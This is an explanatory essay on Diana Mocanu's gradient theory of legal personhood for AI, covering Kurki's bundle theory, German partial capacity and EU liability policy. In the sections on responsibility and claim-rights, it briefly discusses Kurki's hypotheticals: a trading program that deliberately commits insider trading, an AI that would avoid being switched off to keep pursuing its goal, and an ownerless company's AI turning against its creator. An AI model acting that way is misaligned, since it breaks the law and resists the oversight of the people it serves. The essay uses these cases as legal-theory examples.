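# Diana Mocanu's gradient theory of legal personhood for AI systems

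## The article and the legal question behind it

In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, the legal theorist Diana Mădălina Mocanu (2022) argued that legal personhood comes in degrees and in kinds, and that this view helps settle the legal status of AI systems. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as holding rights, duties and powers in its own name, such as a human being or a company. Mocanu sketched what she calls a gradient theory by combining two existing ideas. The first is the legal philosopher Visa Kurki's bundle theory, in which personhood is a cluster of separate legal positions. The second is partial legal capacity, a status in German civil law for entities that have only the rights and duties that particular rules grant them. In her view, the German status can fit AI systems only if Kurki is right about personhood, and if it does fit them, his theory gains support.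 The article is conceptual and does not list rights for AI or draft a statute.

Mocanu took a master's degree in European law at Iași, Romania, in 2017 and then held a doctoral fellowship at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, according to her staff page there, *Diana Mocanu*. She wrote the article at UCLouvain. In her 2024 thesis, *Beyond Persons and Things*, she pursued the same question for the European Union. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki on LEGACY, a project about who can act in law, and runs its subproject on artificial and group agency, according to the university's *LEGACY team members*. Kurki, the philosopher whose theory she had set out to adjust, leads the project. Her April 2026 byline, on an article with Pierre Walckiers in Djordjevic and Raptopoulos (2026), *Métamorphoses du (sujet de) droit*, lists the Helsinki post and a continuing affiliation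 with UCLouvain.

The 2022 article appeared in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, in a special issue on whether robots should have standing. In court, standing is the right to bring a claim. The issue's editors, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022), use the word for both moral and legal status in *Should Robots Have Standing?*. They borrowed the question from Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a landmark of environmental law. David Gunkel, who has written at length on robot rights, also handled Mocanu's manuscript for the journal. The editors placed her among the contributors who look for a way around the division between persons and things. They noted that her solution, unlike another in the issue, does not reuse ancient laws of slavery, "at least not in name".

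In the subtitle, *Painting Continental Legal Shapes Made to Fit Analytical Molds*, "continental" refers to the civil-law systems of the European continent, and the "shapes" are their concepts of person and thing. "Analytical" refers to the analytic tradition in philosophy, whose philosophers insist on clear and consistent concepts. Mocanu wants to know whether the old civil-law concepts meet that standard. She warns that the subtitle can be misread, because "continental" and "analytical" usually name two rival styles of philosophy.

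### Persons and things

Civil law here means the family of codified legal systems that descend from Roman law, as opposed to the common law of England and the United States. The Roman jurist Gaius taught that all law concerns persons, things or actions. Mocanu and Walckiers explain, in the issue that Djordjevic and Raptopoulos edited, that later lawyers largely set aside the third category because actions correspond to what is now court procedure. That left persons, who hold rights, and things, which persons hold rights over. If a delivery robot is a thing, for example, somebody owns it and may sell or scrap it, and a pedestrian it knocks down must find a human being or a company to sue.

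Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, treats natural and artificial persons as the two classical categories of legal person. A natural person is a human being. An artificial or "juristic" person is an entity such as a company, an association or a state. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, credits medieval church lawyers with the decisive step of treating an abbey or a diocese as legally separate from the abbot or bishop who governed it, which did not require believing that the institution could think. Commercial law later used the same device to protect investors' own money from a company's debts. Mocanu notes that lawyers have traditionally tied natural personhood to properties such as consciousness, while they justify artificial personhood by its usefulness to human beings. Much of the argument about AI depends on which of these precedents a writer has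 in mind.

Civil lawyers also separate the capacity to hold rights from the capacity to exercise them. Under section 1 of the German Civil Code, a human being acquires the capacity to hold rights at birth. A baby can therefore inherit and own a house but cannot sell it, because a sale requires a legally effective decision, so a parent or guardian acts in the child's name. The University of Helsinki's *Defining legal agency* also uses the newborn as an example of a legal person who cannot make binding decisions. German lawyers call the capacity to hold rights *Rechtsfähigkeit* and the capacity to exercise them *Geschäftsfähigkeit*. French-speaking lawyers call them *capacité de jouissance* and *capacité d'exercice*. In English, Mocanu uses "legal capacity" for holding rights, whereas Pizzetti, translating from Italian, uses the same phrase for exercising them.

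A trading program may have no interests that a right could protect, yet it performs the acts that a newborn cannot. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018) observed that machines already sent bids, accepted offers and executed contracts. He thinks lawyers make a mistake when they infer from this that the machines are, or should be, persons. His counterexample is the Roman slave, whom the law classed as a thing but whose business dealings created rights and obligations. In his view, a legal system could recognise AI systems as agents in contract law without deciding whether they are persons. Anyone who argues for AI personhood from what software can do has to address this objection.

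### The status question

The status question is whether AI systems are things, persons or something else in law. Mocanu (2021) argued in *Negotiating the legal status of artificial intelligence systems in future societies* that the question matters in practice because the answer determines what legislation applies to the uses of AI and to their consequences. In the 2022 article she adds, following Samir Chopra and Laurence White, that the answer is a matter of decision rather than discovery. Legislators and courts confer the status of person or thing, so inspecting the software cannot reveal it.

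Mocanu therefore leaves out moral status, the question of whether an AI system could be a moral agent, answerable for what it does, or a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. She confines herself to law as something people make, and she warns against inferring what the law ought to do about AI systems from what they are. This keeps the argument manageable, since a court can decide who pays for a collision without settling whether a machine can be conscious. It also means that if an AI system turned out to have interests of its own, the article would supply a legal form for protecting them but no argument that anyone must do so.

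Mocanu separately considers whether the question calls for new law at all, using tests that the scholar Hondius set out in 1980. The problem must fall outside every branch of law, or under several that each resolve only part of it. It must affect broad sections of society and be likely to last. The new law must also rest on principles that the country's constitutional system already accepts. Mocanu thinks the legal status of AI "arguably" passes all these tests, though she admits that the constitutional one is awkward for any reform that would change the system itself.

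She mainly criticizes juridical humanism, the dominant view in Western law that everything is either a person or a thing and that law exists for human beings. She calls it incoherent and points to entities that lawyers have classified strangely. Women and slaves were human beings but not legal persons. Newborn babies are legal persons, although they fit the traditional definition badly. Some legal systems have attributed personhood to rivers, idols and ships. Several European countries now declare that animals are not things, without saying what else they are. One example is Section 285a of the Austrian Civil Code, cited by Pizzetti, which adds that special laws protect animals. Mocanu complains that these legal systems still treat animals much like goods in practice.

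Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others against dividing everything into persons and things. The exclusion of women shows that lawmakers drew the line unjustly, but not that they drew it incoherently. The Roman slave is harder to classify, because the same human being was property and yet, as Pizzetti records, could testify in court and spend a small fund of money. Rivers are easier to classify than they seem. A river in New Zealand is a legal person, but Kurki points out in the University of Helsinki's account of his project that human beings still act for it, just as they act for a baby. The river can therefore count as a person that holds rights but cannot exercise them. Animals are probably the strongest case. Austrian legislators removed them from the category of things without making them persons, and a scheme with only two categories cannot describe the result.

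One possible solution is to add a third category. The Polish legal philosopher Tomasz Pietrzykowski has proposed "non-personal subjects of law", who would hold limited rights. Animals, for instance, would have only the right to have their interests weighed in any legal decision that affects them. Mocanu discusses this proposal and considers where AI systems might fit in such a scheme, but she focuses more on the concept of personhood itself. If personhood is divisible, an entity can have some of it, and there is less need for a third category.

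### The European Union from 2017 to 2026

The European Parliament (2017) raised the possibility of AI personhood early, in a February resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of handling damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last option was to create a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament did not endorse this status, and the resolution placed responsibility, for the present, with a human and not a robot.

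But opposition came quickly. In May 2017 the EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, rejected any legal status for robots because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An open letter to the Commission followed in April 2018, with almost 300 signatories by Mocanu's count. According to Pagallo's summary, the signatories argued that a robot's legal status could not derive from the model of the natural person, the company or the trust (the English arrangement in which trustees manage property for others). The Commission published its own plans for AI that same month and did not mention electronic personhood. Mocanu answers that critics of the idea generally rely on a concept of legal personhood that needs revising. That reply is strong against anyone who assumes that a robot must receive the full set of human or corporate rights, but weaker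 against the objection about moral hazard, which would apply even if the robot received only debts.

An expert group on liability appointed by the Commission raised a more practical objection in its November 2019 report. It held that harm from even fully autonomous technology is generally reducible to risks attributable to existing persons, and that where it is not, new laws aimed at individuals would work better than a new kind of legal person. According to Mocanu, the group conceded that an AI system's personality could in theory consist solely of obligations. But civil liability is a liability to pay, so whoever bears it needs assets. If a court ordered a robot with no assets to compensate the injured pedestrian, the robot could not pay. Giving it property would mean deciding how it acquires that property and how it acts in transactions. Later writers have responded by proposing to set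 assets aside for AI systems. Mocanu reports the objection in the 2022 article but does not answer it.

In October 2020 Parliament sided with the experts. By 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the Commission for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems. Parliament added that AI systems needed no legal personality and that their sole task was to serve humanity. Pizzetti calls this a sort of political volte-face, and Mocanu likewise thinks Parliament abandoned an earlier ambition. Both descriptions seem somewhat strong, given how little Parliament had committed itself to in 2017.

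Mocanu objects that the EU was patching old categories. It picked out sectors, identified problems and amended existing rules one at a time, which she describes, borrowing from Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert, as amendment "through *ad hoc* patches". She doubts that this will work where a long production chain makes it impossible to trace harm to anyone in particular. She also objects to the 2020 resolution's two tiers, with strict liability (liability without fault) for high-risk systems and a rebuttable presumption of fault for the rest. As she reads it, strict liability had previously applied throughout, so Parliament warned of growing risks and then softened the rules for operators. She instead adopts Papakonstantinou and de Hert's approach of making the AI system a legal person, so that the victim deals with one party rather than a string of firms in several countries. That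 is a real advantage, but, as the experts pointed out, a single defendant helps only if it can pay.

In 2022, Mocanu thought it was too early to call the idea of electronic persons dead, but the EU has since moved towards treating AI systems as products. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that took this approach and created no new kind of person, though it dropped the proposal in its work programme of February 2025. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general regulation on AI, also treats AI systems as products and sorts them by risk, as Pizzetti describes. A separate Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 to replace its 1985 rules, covers software and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. Claims outside product liability, such as one against a careless operator, remain largely a matter for national law.

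## Kurki's bundle theory and the case of a trading program

Investment banks use programs that trade shares faster than any person could, and nobody approves most of the individual trades. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2019) uses such a program to examine what would make an AI system a legal person, and Mocanu takes up the example. The program is not currently a legal person, because each of its trades is legally the bank's. Kurki offers a framework for debating whether this should change and leaves the choice to others.

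### One share sale

Kurki works in analytical jurisprudence, the branch of legal theory that breaks legal concepts into their parts. Its analysis of rights usually starts with the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who showed in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different relations. Suppose the program offers 100 of the bank's shares at €50 each and a pension fund accepts. The bank then has a duty to deliver the shares, and the fund has a claim-right to receive them, which is the same relation described from the fund's side. The fund also has a duty to pay €5,000, and the bank has a claim-right to receive it.

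A competence is the power to create such duties. Before the fund accepted, neither side owed the other anything. But while the offer stood, the fund could change the bank's legal position by accepting, even if the bank no longer liked the price. Hohfeld called the bank's openness to such a change a liability, a term that in his usage has nothing to do with paying damages.

The program holds none of these positions. It sent the offer, but in law the bank made it, and the bank must deliver the shares and may sue for the money.

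### The orthodox view and Kurki's objection

Most lawyers define a legal person as whatever can hold rights and duties, which Kurki calls the orthodox view. In his 2023 book, he distinguishes several versions. Some writers require at least one right or duty, others require both, and civil lawyers usually require the capacity to hold them. In 2014 a New York court refused chimpanzees the legal rights of human beings because they cannot bear legal responsibilities. Kurki points out that a test requiring both rights and duties would exclude babies too. He also doubts that the sharp division between persons and things is as old as lawyers suppose. Gaius discussed slaves under both headings, and Kurki traces the strict division to Renaissance scholars and later German writers, notably Friedrich Carl von Savigny.

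His main objection is that the orthodox view clashes with modern theories of what a right is. On the interest theory, an entity holds a claim-right if someone else's duty serves its interests. On the will theory, the holder is whoever controls the duty, as a creditor does who can demand payment or waive the debt. The argument then goes as follows:

1. On the orthodox view, holding rights makes an entity a legal person, and an entity that can hold neither rights nor duties is not one.
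2. Nearly all lawyers agree that newborn babies are legal persons and that animals and foetuses are not.
3. On the interest theory, animals hold rights, because welfare statutes forbid people to make them suffer unnecessarily. Foetuses hold rights too, for example against certain forms of abortion, as Kurki (2017) argued in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. The orthodox view would therefore make persons of both.
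4. On the will theory, babies hold no rights, because they cannot demand or waive anything. The orthodox view would therefore deny that they are persons.

The orthodox view produces the wrong list of legal persons whichever theory of rights a lawyer prefers. Delivery robots raise the same difficulty, because a Virginia statute gives robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", which, read literally, would make each one a legal person. Kurki doubts that the statute gives robots rights, since it uses similar words about bicycles. Even if it does, he says, a driver who crushed a robot would presumably compensate its owner, not the robot.

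A defender of the orthodox view can reply that animals enjoy some protection, but no legislator has given them the general capacity to hold rights. Kurki accepts that the idea of such a capacity makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights through contracts and accidents. He finds it superfluous in criminal law, because a legislature can protect someone by making it a crime to kill them, without first declaring that they can hold rights. He imagines a woman, Solveig, who may own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may kill without consequence, and finds it strange to call her a legal person. The example is persuasive about human beings but less so about programs, because companies, like programs, have no body to protect, yet everyone agrees that companies are legal persons.

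Fasel (2021), in *Shaving Ockham*, proposes a simpler repair, which equates legal personhood with holding fundamental rights. These rights protect basic interests, do not easily give way to competing interests and come with access to a court. Animals have only weak rights under welfare law, while babies have fundamental ones, so his definition gets the familiar cases right without a long list of criteria. But Fasel writes mainly about animals and expressly leaves duties aside. People who want a trading program to be a legal person usually want it to make contracts and pay for losses, and a definition based on fundamental rights offers little guidance on either.

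### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki keeps the modern theories of rights and the agreed list of persons, and gives up the definition. Mocanu identifies his method as reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting general principles and settled judgements to each other until they fit. The result depends heavily on which judgements count as settled, and *Animals, slaves, and beyond* (Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu, 2021) examines the part that values play in Kurki's choice. Fasel counts five such judgements, about living human beings, animals and foetuses, slaves, the difference between adults and infants, and companies. Kurki fitted his theory to these cases and then applied it to programs. None of the five is about AI, so there is no agreed verdict on a program against which to check the result.

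In the bundle theory, legal personhood is a cluster property, which means that whether something has it depends on a weighted list of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. Kurki compares it with ownership, which many theorists also treat as a bundle. Possession is part of ownership, but a borrower can possess a car without owning it. Similarly, an animal can hold some rights without being a legal person.

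Kurki calls the features on his list incidents and divides them into passive and active. The passive incidents are those that a baby already has. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, the capacity to benefit from contracts made in the baby's name, and protection from being owned. They also include means of redress, namely standing in court, victim status in criminal law, and compensation for harm. The active incidents are legal competences, which an adult exercises without a representative, and legal responsibility. Mocanu matches passive personhood to the civil-law capacity to hold rights and active personhood to the capacity to exercise them.

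The trading program has none of these incidents. The bank owns it and may delete it. It has no property, nobody can contract for its benefit, it cannot sue, and its acts count as the bank's.

Kurki admits that his theory is harder to explain than the orthodox view and leaves the boundary of personhood fuzzy, a difficulty that Mocanu presses. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki never says what we need the concept of legal personhood for. Kurki partly answers this in the 2023 book. A lawyer who knows that someone is a natural person, or that a firm is a limited company, can infer a set of rights and duties. Outside such ready-made categories, he thinks, personhood is mostly a conclusion that lawyers draw once they know what rights and duties an entity has. On this view, deciding an entity's status settles less than Mocanu suggests when she says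 that it determines which law applies. No ready-made category exists for AI systems, so a judge could not work out who pays for a bad trade by first deciding whether the program is a person.

### Value and responsibility

Kurki sorts the debate about AI into three contexts: ultimate value, responsibility (Mocanu says "liability") and commerce. For this purpose, he assumes a "strong" AI, one that can act like a human being in the relevant respects, whether or not it really thinks. In his view, a program does not need an inner understanding of a contract if the other parties can rely on it to adjust its behaviour once it has signed.

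The idea of ultimate value comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Kurki (2022) explains in *Can Nature Hold Rights?* that a computer has instrumental value because it is useful, while a painting may have intrinsic value to people regardless of its effects. Both kinds of value depend on beings whose well-being matters in itself, and those beings have ultimate value. Kurki thinks only sentient beings have it, so a trading program without feelings would have only instrumental value to the bank.

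If some AI had ultimate value, others could owe it duties, and it could be a purely passive legal person, as a baby is, though it would not become one automatically. In the 2019 chapter, Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots that people believe can feel pain. If the robots do have ultimate value, the Act would give them rights, but they would still be property, much as animals are. He would probably call them legal persons if nobody could own them and they had wide-ranging protection, so that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

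In the responsibility context, Kurki imagines a more capable trading program that owns property and answers for its own acts. It calculates that insider trading will be profitable even with the risk of a fine, acquires the information illegally, and is caught. The program pays the fine and compensates the investors who lost money, while its designers are not punished. Kurki thinks punishment can make sense as deterrence, because a program with a goal has reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from pursuing that goal. This requires no self-interest. He adds that designers cannot always predict what a learning system will do, and that courts could still punish people who build a criminal program on purpose.

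The argument depends heavily on the assumption of strong AI. Penalties cannot deter a program that doesn't take them into account, so it makes more sense to threaten the bank, which can change the software or stop using it.

### From tool to legal person

Kurki thinks his theory has most to offer in commerce. Writers on AI usually distinguish three possibilities. If the program is a tool, any contract it makes binds the bank, though the bank may be able to sue the designer. If the program is a representative, like an employee with limited authority, the bank may escape a contract that exceeds that authority. The third possibility is that the program is a legal person and trades on its own behalf.

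Kurki thinks this scheme fails to distinguish whose assets are at stake from who controls the decisions. He separates the two with the notion of a legal platform, a named set of rights and duties as distinct from whoever holds or administers it. When Mary sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., Kurki treats it as a second platform for Mary rather than a second person. She can lose her house over a contract she signs as Mary, but normally not over the debts of Mary Inc. Someone can also have control without having assets at stake. A teenager's father may have a say in how she spends her savings, even though his creditors cannot touch them.

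The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how a program might acquire a platform under existing American law. The owner of a limited liability company could sign an agreement under which the company has no board and takes whatever legal actions the program determines. If a bank did this with a subsidiary, Kurki would compare the result to the fund that a Roman master let a slave trade with. The bank's losses would be limited, but the bank could end the arrangement at will. In Bayern's proposal, the owner then withdraws. A uniform act allows such companies to go ninety days without members, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit. Kurki does not vouch for the legal analysis, but he agrees that if it is right, the program would become a legal person.

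| Arrangement | Assets at stake | Control of the trades | Is the program a legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The bank's | Every trade counts as the bank's own | No |
| Representative | The bank's, and perhaps some of the program's own | The bank may reject trades beyond the program's authority | Not in the full sense |
| Subsidiary run by the program | The subsidiary's, but the bank can end the arrangement | The program, perhaps with a board that can cancel trades | Not in the full sense |
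| Company with no owner | The company's alone | The program | Yes |

In 2023 Kurki added responsibility as a third scale, because a program might make binding contracts while someone else was responsible for the harm it caused. A legislator could set the three scales at different levels.

### Claim-rights without ultimate value

The ownerless company poses a problem for Kurki because someone must hold the claim-right if the pension fund owes it money, but he has said that claim-rights normally belong only to beings of ultimate value. He solves it with the example of a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in doing their work without interference, and that interest passes to their successors. An AI that ran the foundation alone could have the same interest and hold claim-rights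 on the same basis. If the foundation's rules required the AI to be replaced every five years, the old one would lose its claim-rights when it left office. The foundation's purpose comes from the humans who set it up, and the AI would have rights only as the administrator of their project.

Mocanu accepts most of this but finds no explanation of why ultimate value should matter to legal status, even if an AI had it. She suspects that Kurki has merely moved the question into ethics. The 2019 chapter does connect the two. A duty not to damage the bank's server concerns the server, but people owe it to the bank. On Kurki's account, people can normally owe duties only to a being of ultimate value, and passive personhood consists largely of the claims that correspond to such duties. Ultimate value therefore makes an entity eligible for passive personhood without settling its status, so Kurki can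 hold that animals have ultimate value but are not legal persons.

Mocanu is right about the move into ethics, and Kurki acknowledges it in 2023. Raz denied that animals can hold rights, the philosopher Matthew Kramer thinks they can, and Kurki describes their disagreement as ethical, not factual. This is awkward for Mocanu's project, which sets moral status aside and treats legal status as a matter of decision. Kurki does not think a legislature can make just anything a legal person. He says it could not make a sip of coffee one, and that a statute naming a river as a person may be valid but still be best explained as giving rights to somebody else. He allows that judges may have to apply such a statute as if the river were a person, so his limit affects how theorists describe the arrangement more than what happens in court.

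Kurki does not hold to the limit in every case. Near the end of the 2019 chapter, he considers an ownerless company whose AI, perhaps through a programming error, starts to pursue a purpose that harms its creator and everyone else. The AI has no ultimate value and no longer serves a human project. Kurki still classifies it as a legal person for as long as the legal system recognises its contracts, because the duties under those contracts must be owed to someone and nobody else is left. He thinks the legal system would probably be making a moral mistake. But if such a program can be a legal person, ultimate value does not decide legal personhood in commerce, and Mocanu is right to doubt its importance there.

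## A company awaiting registration: from partial capacity to a gradient

The founders of a German company often need to buy equipment and hire staff before the company is on the commercial register. Schirmer explains in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that under German law a company about to be incorporated can itself conclude the sales and employment contracts that its formation requires, but it has no capacity for anything that depends on registration. German lawyers call such a company a *Vorgesellschaft*, or preliminary company, and Mocanu describes it as an entity of its own kind, subject to its articles of association and to the parts of company law that do not presuppose registration. Mocanu considers this kind of partial legal capacity for AI systems.

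An unborn child has a similar status. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, notes that the German Civil Code protects a child against prenatal injury and treats it as able to inherit once conceived, so a child whose father dies during the pregnancy can be among his heirs.

Mocanu finds parallels to the preliminary company in Romania and Belgium. Article 205 of the Romanian Civil Code lets a company acquire rights and obligations from the date of its founding document, but only those it needs to come into existence validly. She reports that in Belgium, founders can rent an office on the future company's behalf, and the company takes over the contract once it exists. The Belgian rule is a weaker parallel, because a company can take over a lease without having had any legal capacity when the founders signed it.

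Both the preliminary company and the unborn child are on their way to full personhood, and Mocanu calls their partial capacity a transitional state. An AI system is not on its way to another legal status, so a better precedent is the homeowners' association, whose partial capacity Germany's Federal Court of Justice has recognised. Such an association can manage a building for decades without becoming another kind of legal person.

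### The sophisticated servant

Schirmer, a German specialist in private law, proposed giving AI systems this partial status, and Mocanu works from the full version of the proposal in his 2020 chapter. He agrees with the European Parliament's 2017 resolution that autonomous systems leave gaps in responsibility, and he thinks legal personality could close many of them. But it would also lead to what he calls the "humanization trap". In Western legal systems, he argues, personality is mainly a moral matter, so lawyers presume that a person has any given right unless somebody justifies an exception. If a delivery robot were a person, its owner would have to explain why it lacked the protection of employment law, or even constitutional rights. Under partial capacity, anyone who wanted to give the robot such rights would instead have to explain why it needs them to deliver parcels.

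The trap looks less dangerous if AI systems are compared with companies instead of human beings. A registered company is a full legal person, but nobody has to justify denying it paid holiday. A legislature that modelled the legal status of AI systems on that of companies could avoid much of the trap without partial capacity. Schirmer's reversal of the burden would still be useful, because courts have granted companies some constitutional rights.

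He proposes that a system's function should determine its legal capacities. He thinks present systems are "sophisticated servants": an autonomous car drives for its passenger, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. He would recognise them as legal subjects wherever a servant's status solves a legal problem, and he names contract formation and criminal law as candidates. He allows that future systems may need protection from their own masters but does not consider this urgent. He says the proposal would mainly gain time, and compares it to driving only as fast as one can see ahead.

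The German jurist Marietta Auer argued soon afterwards, in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), that software needs no partial capacity. She was answering the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, but her argument about contracts also applies to Schirmer. Teubner wanted to treat software like a human representative who makes contracts for somebody else. A representative knows that he is making a declaration of his own. Software has no such awareness, and Auer thinks Teubner invents it because his analogy requires it. She adds that the law makes representatives liable for exceeding their authority so that they will stay within it, whereas a firm can program its software to stay within its authority.

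Auer is right that the threat of liability is a strange way to control a program. Her argument doesn't settle what happens to a seller who receives an order the firm never wanted, but existing law can do so by treating every order the program places as the firm's own. Giving the program a servant's status would change the result only if it let the firm disown the order, which would leave the seller worse off.

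Partial capacity also has a bad history, which Mocanu reports from Schirmer's work. Gruber traces the idea that legal capacity develops in stages to Eugen Ehrlich's 1909 book on the subject, but the definition of partial capacity dates from the 1930s. It grew out of the criticism that two tiers of capacity, for holding rights and for exercising them, did not match how legal systems treated minors or had once treated women and slaves. On the new view, there were many legal capacities, and each came only from specific legal rules. In Nazi Germany this view served to justify taking rights away from Jews step by step in the years before the war. The concept survived in later judgments on unborn children and preliminary companies.

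This history weakens Schirmer's claim that partial capacity is about adding rights, since the state used the same concept to take them away. If people have only the rights that particular rules grant, a government can repeal those rules one at a time. People also need some rights that no legislature may remove, and Mocanu includes this limit in her theory.

### Two conditional claims

Mocanu argues that partial capacity can answer the status question for AI systems only if we understand personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does. A preliminary company has some incidents and lacks others, which is hard to explain if personhood is all or nothing. She also argues that if partial capacity does suit AI systems, its flexibility further confirms the bundle theory.

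Mocanu's reasoning here is sound as long as the grounds for thinking that partial capacity suits AI systems do not already include the bundle theory. Her first claim is that partial capacity suits AI systems only if the bundle theory is right. Anyone who accepts this and then finds that partial capacity does suit them can infer that the bundle theory is right, so her second claim follows from the first. The argument would be circular if she used the bundle theory to justify partial capacity and partial capacity to justify the bundle theory, but she asserts neither of these justifications outright.

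Such grounds are hard to find. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter, so nobody can point to an AI system with partial capacity that works well. P rests instead on an argument that partial capacity would work for AI systems. If that argument relies on the bundle theory to show that an AI system can have a few incidents without the rest, P cannot count as evidence for the theory. The German company is better evidence, because courts accepted its status without considering AI or Kurki. But it supports the theory directly, so the AI case adds little.

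The first claim is also doubtful. Schirmer presents partial capacity as an alternative to legal personality, so he can recommend it for AI systems without revising the concept of a person. Polish law already separates legal capacity from legal personality. Wojtczak (2021), in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, describes organisations that are not legal persons under the Civil Code but have legal capacity by statute.

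A defender of the traditional view could instead say that the preliminary company is a person with few rights. Alexander and colleagues quote a New York judge who called the categories of personhood "all-or-nothing" in a 2015 case about chimpanzees. One can agree that an entity either is or is not a person and still think that persons differ greatly in their rights. Mocanu writes in her conclusion that accepting partial capacity means accepting the bundle theory or, at the very least, that personhood is a cluster concept. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is roughly Wojtczak's view, since she accepts the general spirit of Kurki's theory but not all its details.

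### From bundle to gradient

Mocanu then raises the sorites paradox as a problem for the bundle theory. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, so by repeating the step one can conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if an entity with ten incidents of personhood is a legal person, it is hard to believe that losing one would change this, or that losing another would. Any threshold between a bundle and a non-bundle therefore seems arbitrary.

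Mocanu suggests replacing the bundle with a gradient, and compares the gradient to the colour models that computers use. On a screen, each colour is a mixture of red, green and blue light, usually written as three numbers from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). Their totals are equal, but they are different colours, and neither is more of a colour than the other. Similarly, two entities might have the same number of incidents but of different kinds. In Mocanu's view, the word "bundle" suggests a random collection, whereas a gradient takes account of the kinds of incidents, so that an entity can be a legal person for some purposes only. She recalls the masks of ancient actors, which gave law its idea of a person who can appear as a seller at one time and as an accused at another.

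An entity's function determines which incidents it should have. Mocanu suggests that function links the abstract purpose of a legal status to the concrete competences that serve that purpose. She uses "function" to mean what people use a system for, which may be much less than it can do. A program might be able to draft wills, but if its job is to order timber, it needs only the capacities for that. A company's articles state its function, though usually so vaguely that nobody can challenge a transaction for exceeding them. To prevent abuse, Mocanu suggests registries that would list the functions of AI systems and the capacities they need.

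The registries don't fit the German precedent well, because a preliminary company has partial capacity only while it is unregistered. Mocanu notices this and takes it to mean that people decide which legal persons to list. A harder problem is that a developer could truthfully register a general-purpose model for almost any use, which would make its entry as vague as a company's articles.

Mocanu cites Anne Conway, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, as a precedent. According to a recent reading of Conway's work, creatures lie on a spectrum, and some are more of a person than others. There may be a threshold, and some conditions may be sufficient for passing it, but none is necessary. The parallel is loose, because Conway was writing about the nature of creatures and Mocanu about a status that legislators confer.

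Mocanu holds that legislators can add or remove most incidents, but they cannot deprive human beings of their human rights, and people cannot renounce certain rights themselves. This one firm limit rules out the Nazis' use of partial capacity. Mocanu has to take the limit from human rights law because it does not follow from the gradient, since any component of a colour can fall to zero.

Mocanu's gradient still faces the sorites paradox because it keeps a threshold, and one can ask why that threshold lies where it does. Without a threshold, lawyers would ask which incidents an entity has and never need to say when it becomes a person. The comparison with colours does not help, because the boundary between red and orange raises the same paradox. The paradox is probably a smaller problem for law than for philosophy. Legislators often set somewhat arbitrary thresholds, such as adulthood at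 eighteen, and a judge deciding whether a preliminary company owes wages needs to know only about that duty.

Auer has a different objection to thresholds. She denies that software could become increasingly intelligent until it had to have legal capacity. This is a good objection to Teubner, but it largely does not apply to Mocanu's 2022 article, where the gradient measures the incidents that the law grants rather than the software's abilities.

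The gradient adds less to Kurki's theory than the new name suggests. Kurki had already weighted his list of incidents and distinguished passive from active ones, and by 2023 he was using three separate scales for AI in commerce. Mocanu says the important premise, that personhood is a complex attribute, holds whichever metaphor one chooses. Her colour metaphor may even mislead, because colours shade into one another, while a legislature often grants or removes a right in a single step. Wojtczak calls personhood "gradable" but also discrete and discontinuous. Mocanu's main addition is probably the role of function, which she takes from Schirmer. Kurki's theory helps describe the incidents an entity has, and function gives a reason for granting some and withholding others.

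### Four entities and five incidents

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to order timber and screws, and a legislature has given such agents partial capacity on Schirmer's model. The agent can make purchases that bind the firm, but it owns nothing, and the firm pays for any harm. The table compares this agent with three other entities to illustrate the difference between number and kind. It simplifies the law.

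| Incident | Young child | Registered company | Unregistered company | AI purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life and body | Yes | No | No | No |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | As far as its formation requires | No |
| Suing in its own name | Yes, through a parent | Yes | As far as its formation requires | No |
| Making binding contracts | No | Yes, through its directors | As far as its formation requires | Yes, for the firm's purchases |
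| Liability for harm | No | Yes | As far as its formation requires | No |

One entity clearly ranks above another if it has every incident the other has and at least one more. By this test, the registered company ranks above the unregistered one and the AI agent. The child cannot be ranked against any of the other three, because it is the only one that has protection of life and body but cannot make contracts. Counting incidents would put the registered company above the child by four to three, but hardly anyone would accept that as a measure of who is more of a person.

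The unregistered company and the AI agent are hard to rank even on the single incident of making contracts, because their functions differ and neither simply has more of the same competence. The company can hire its first employee, which the agent cannot do. The agent can keep buying timber for years, which the company can do only if its formation requires it.

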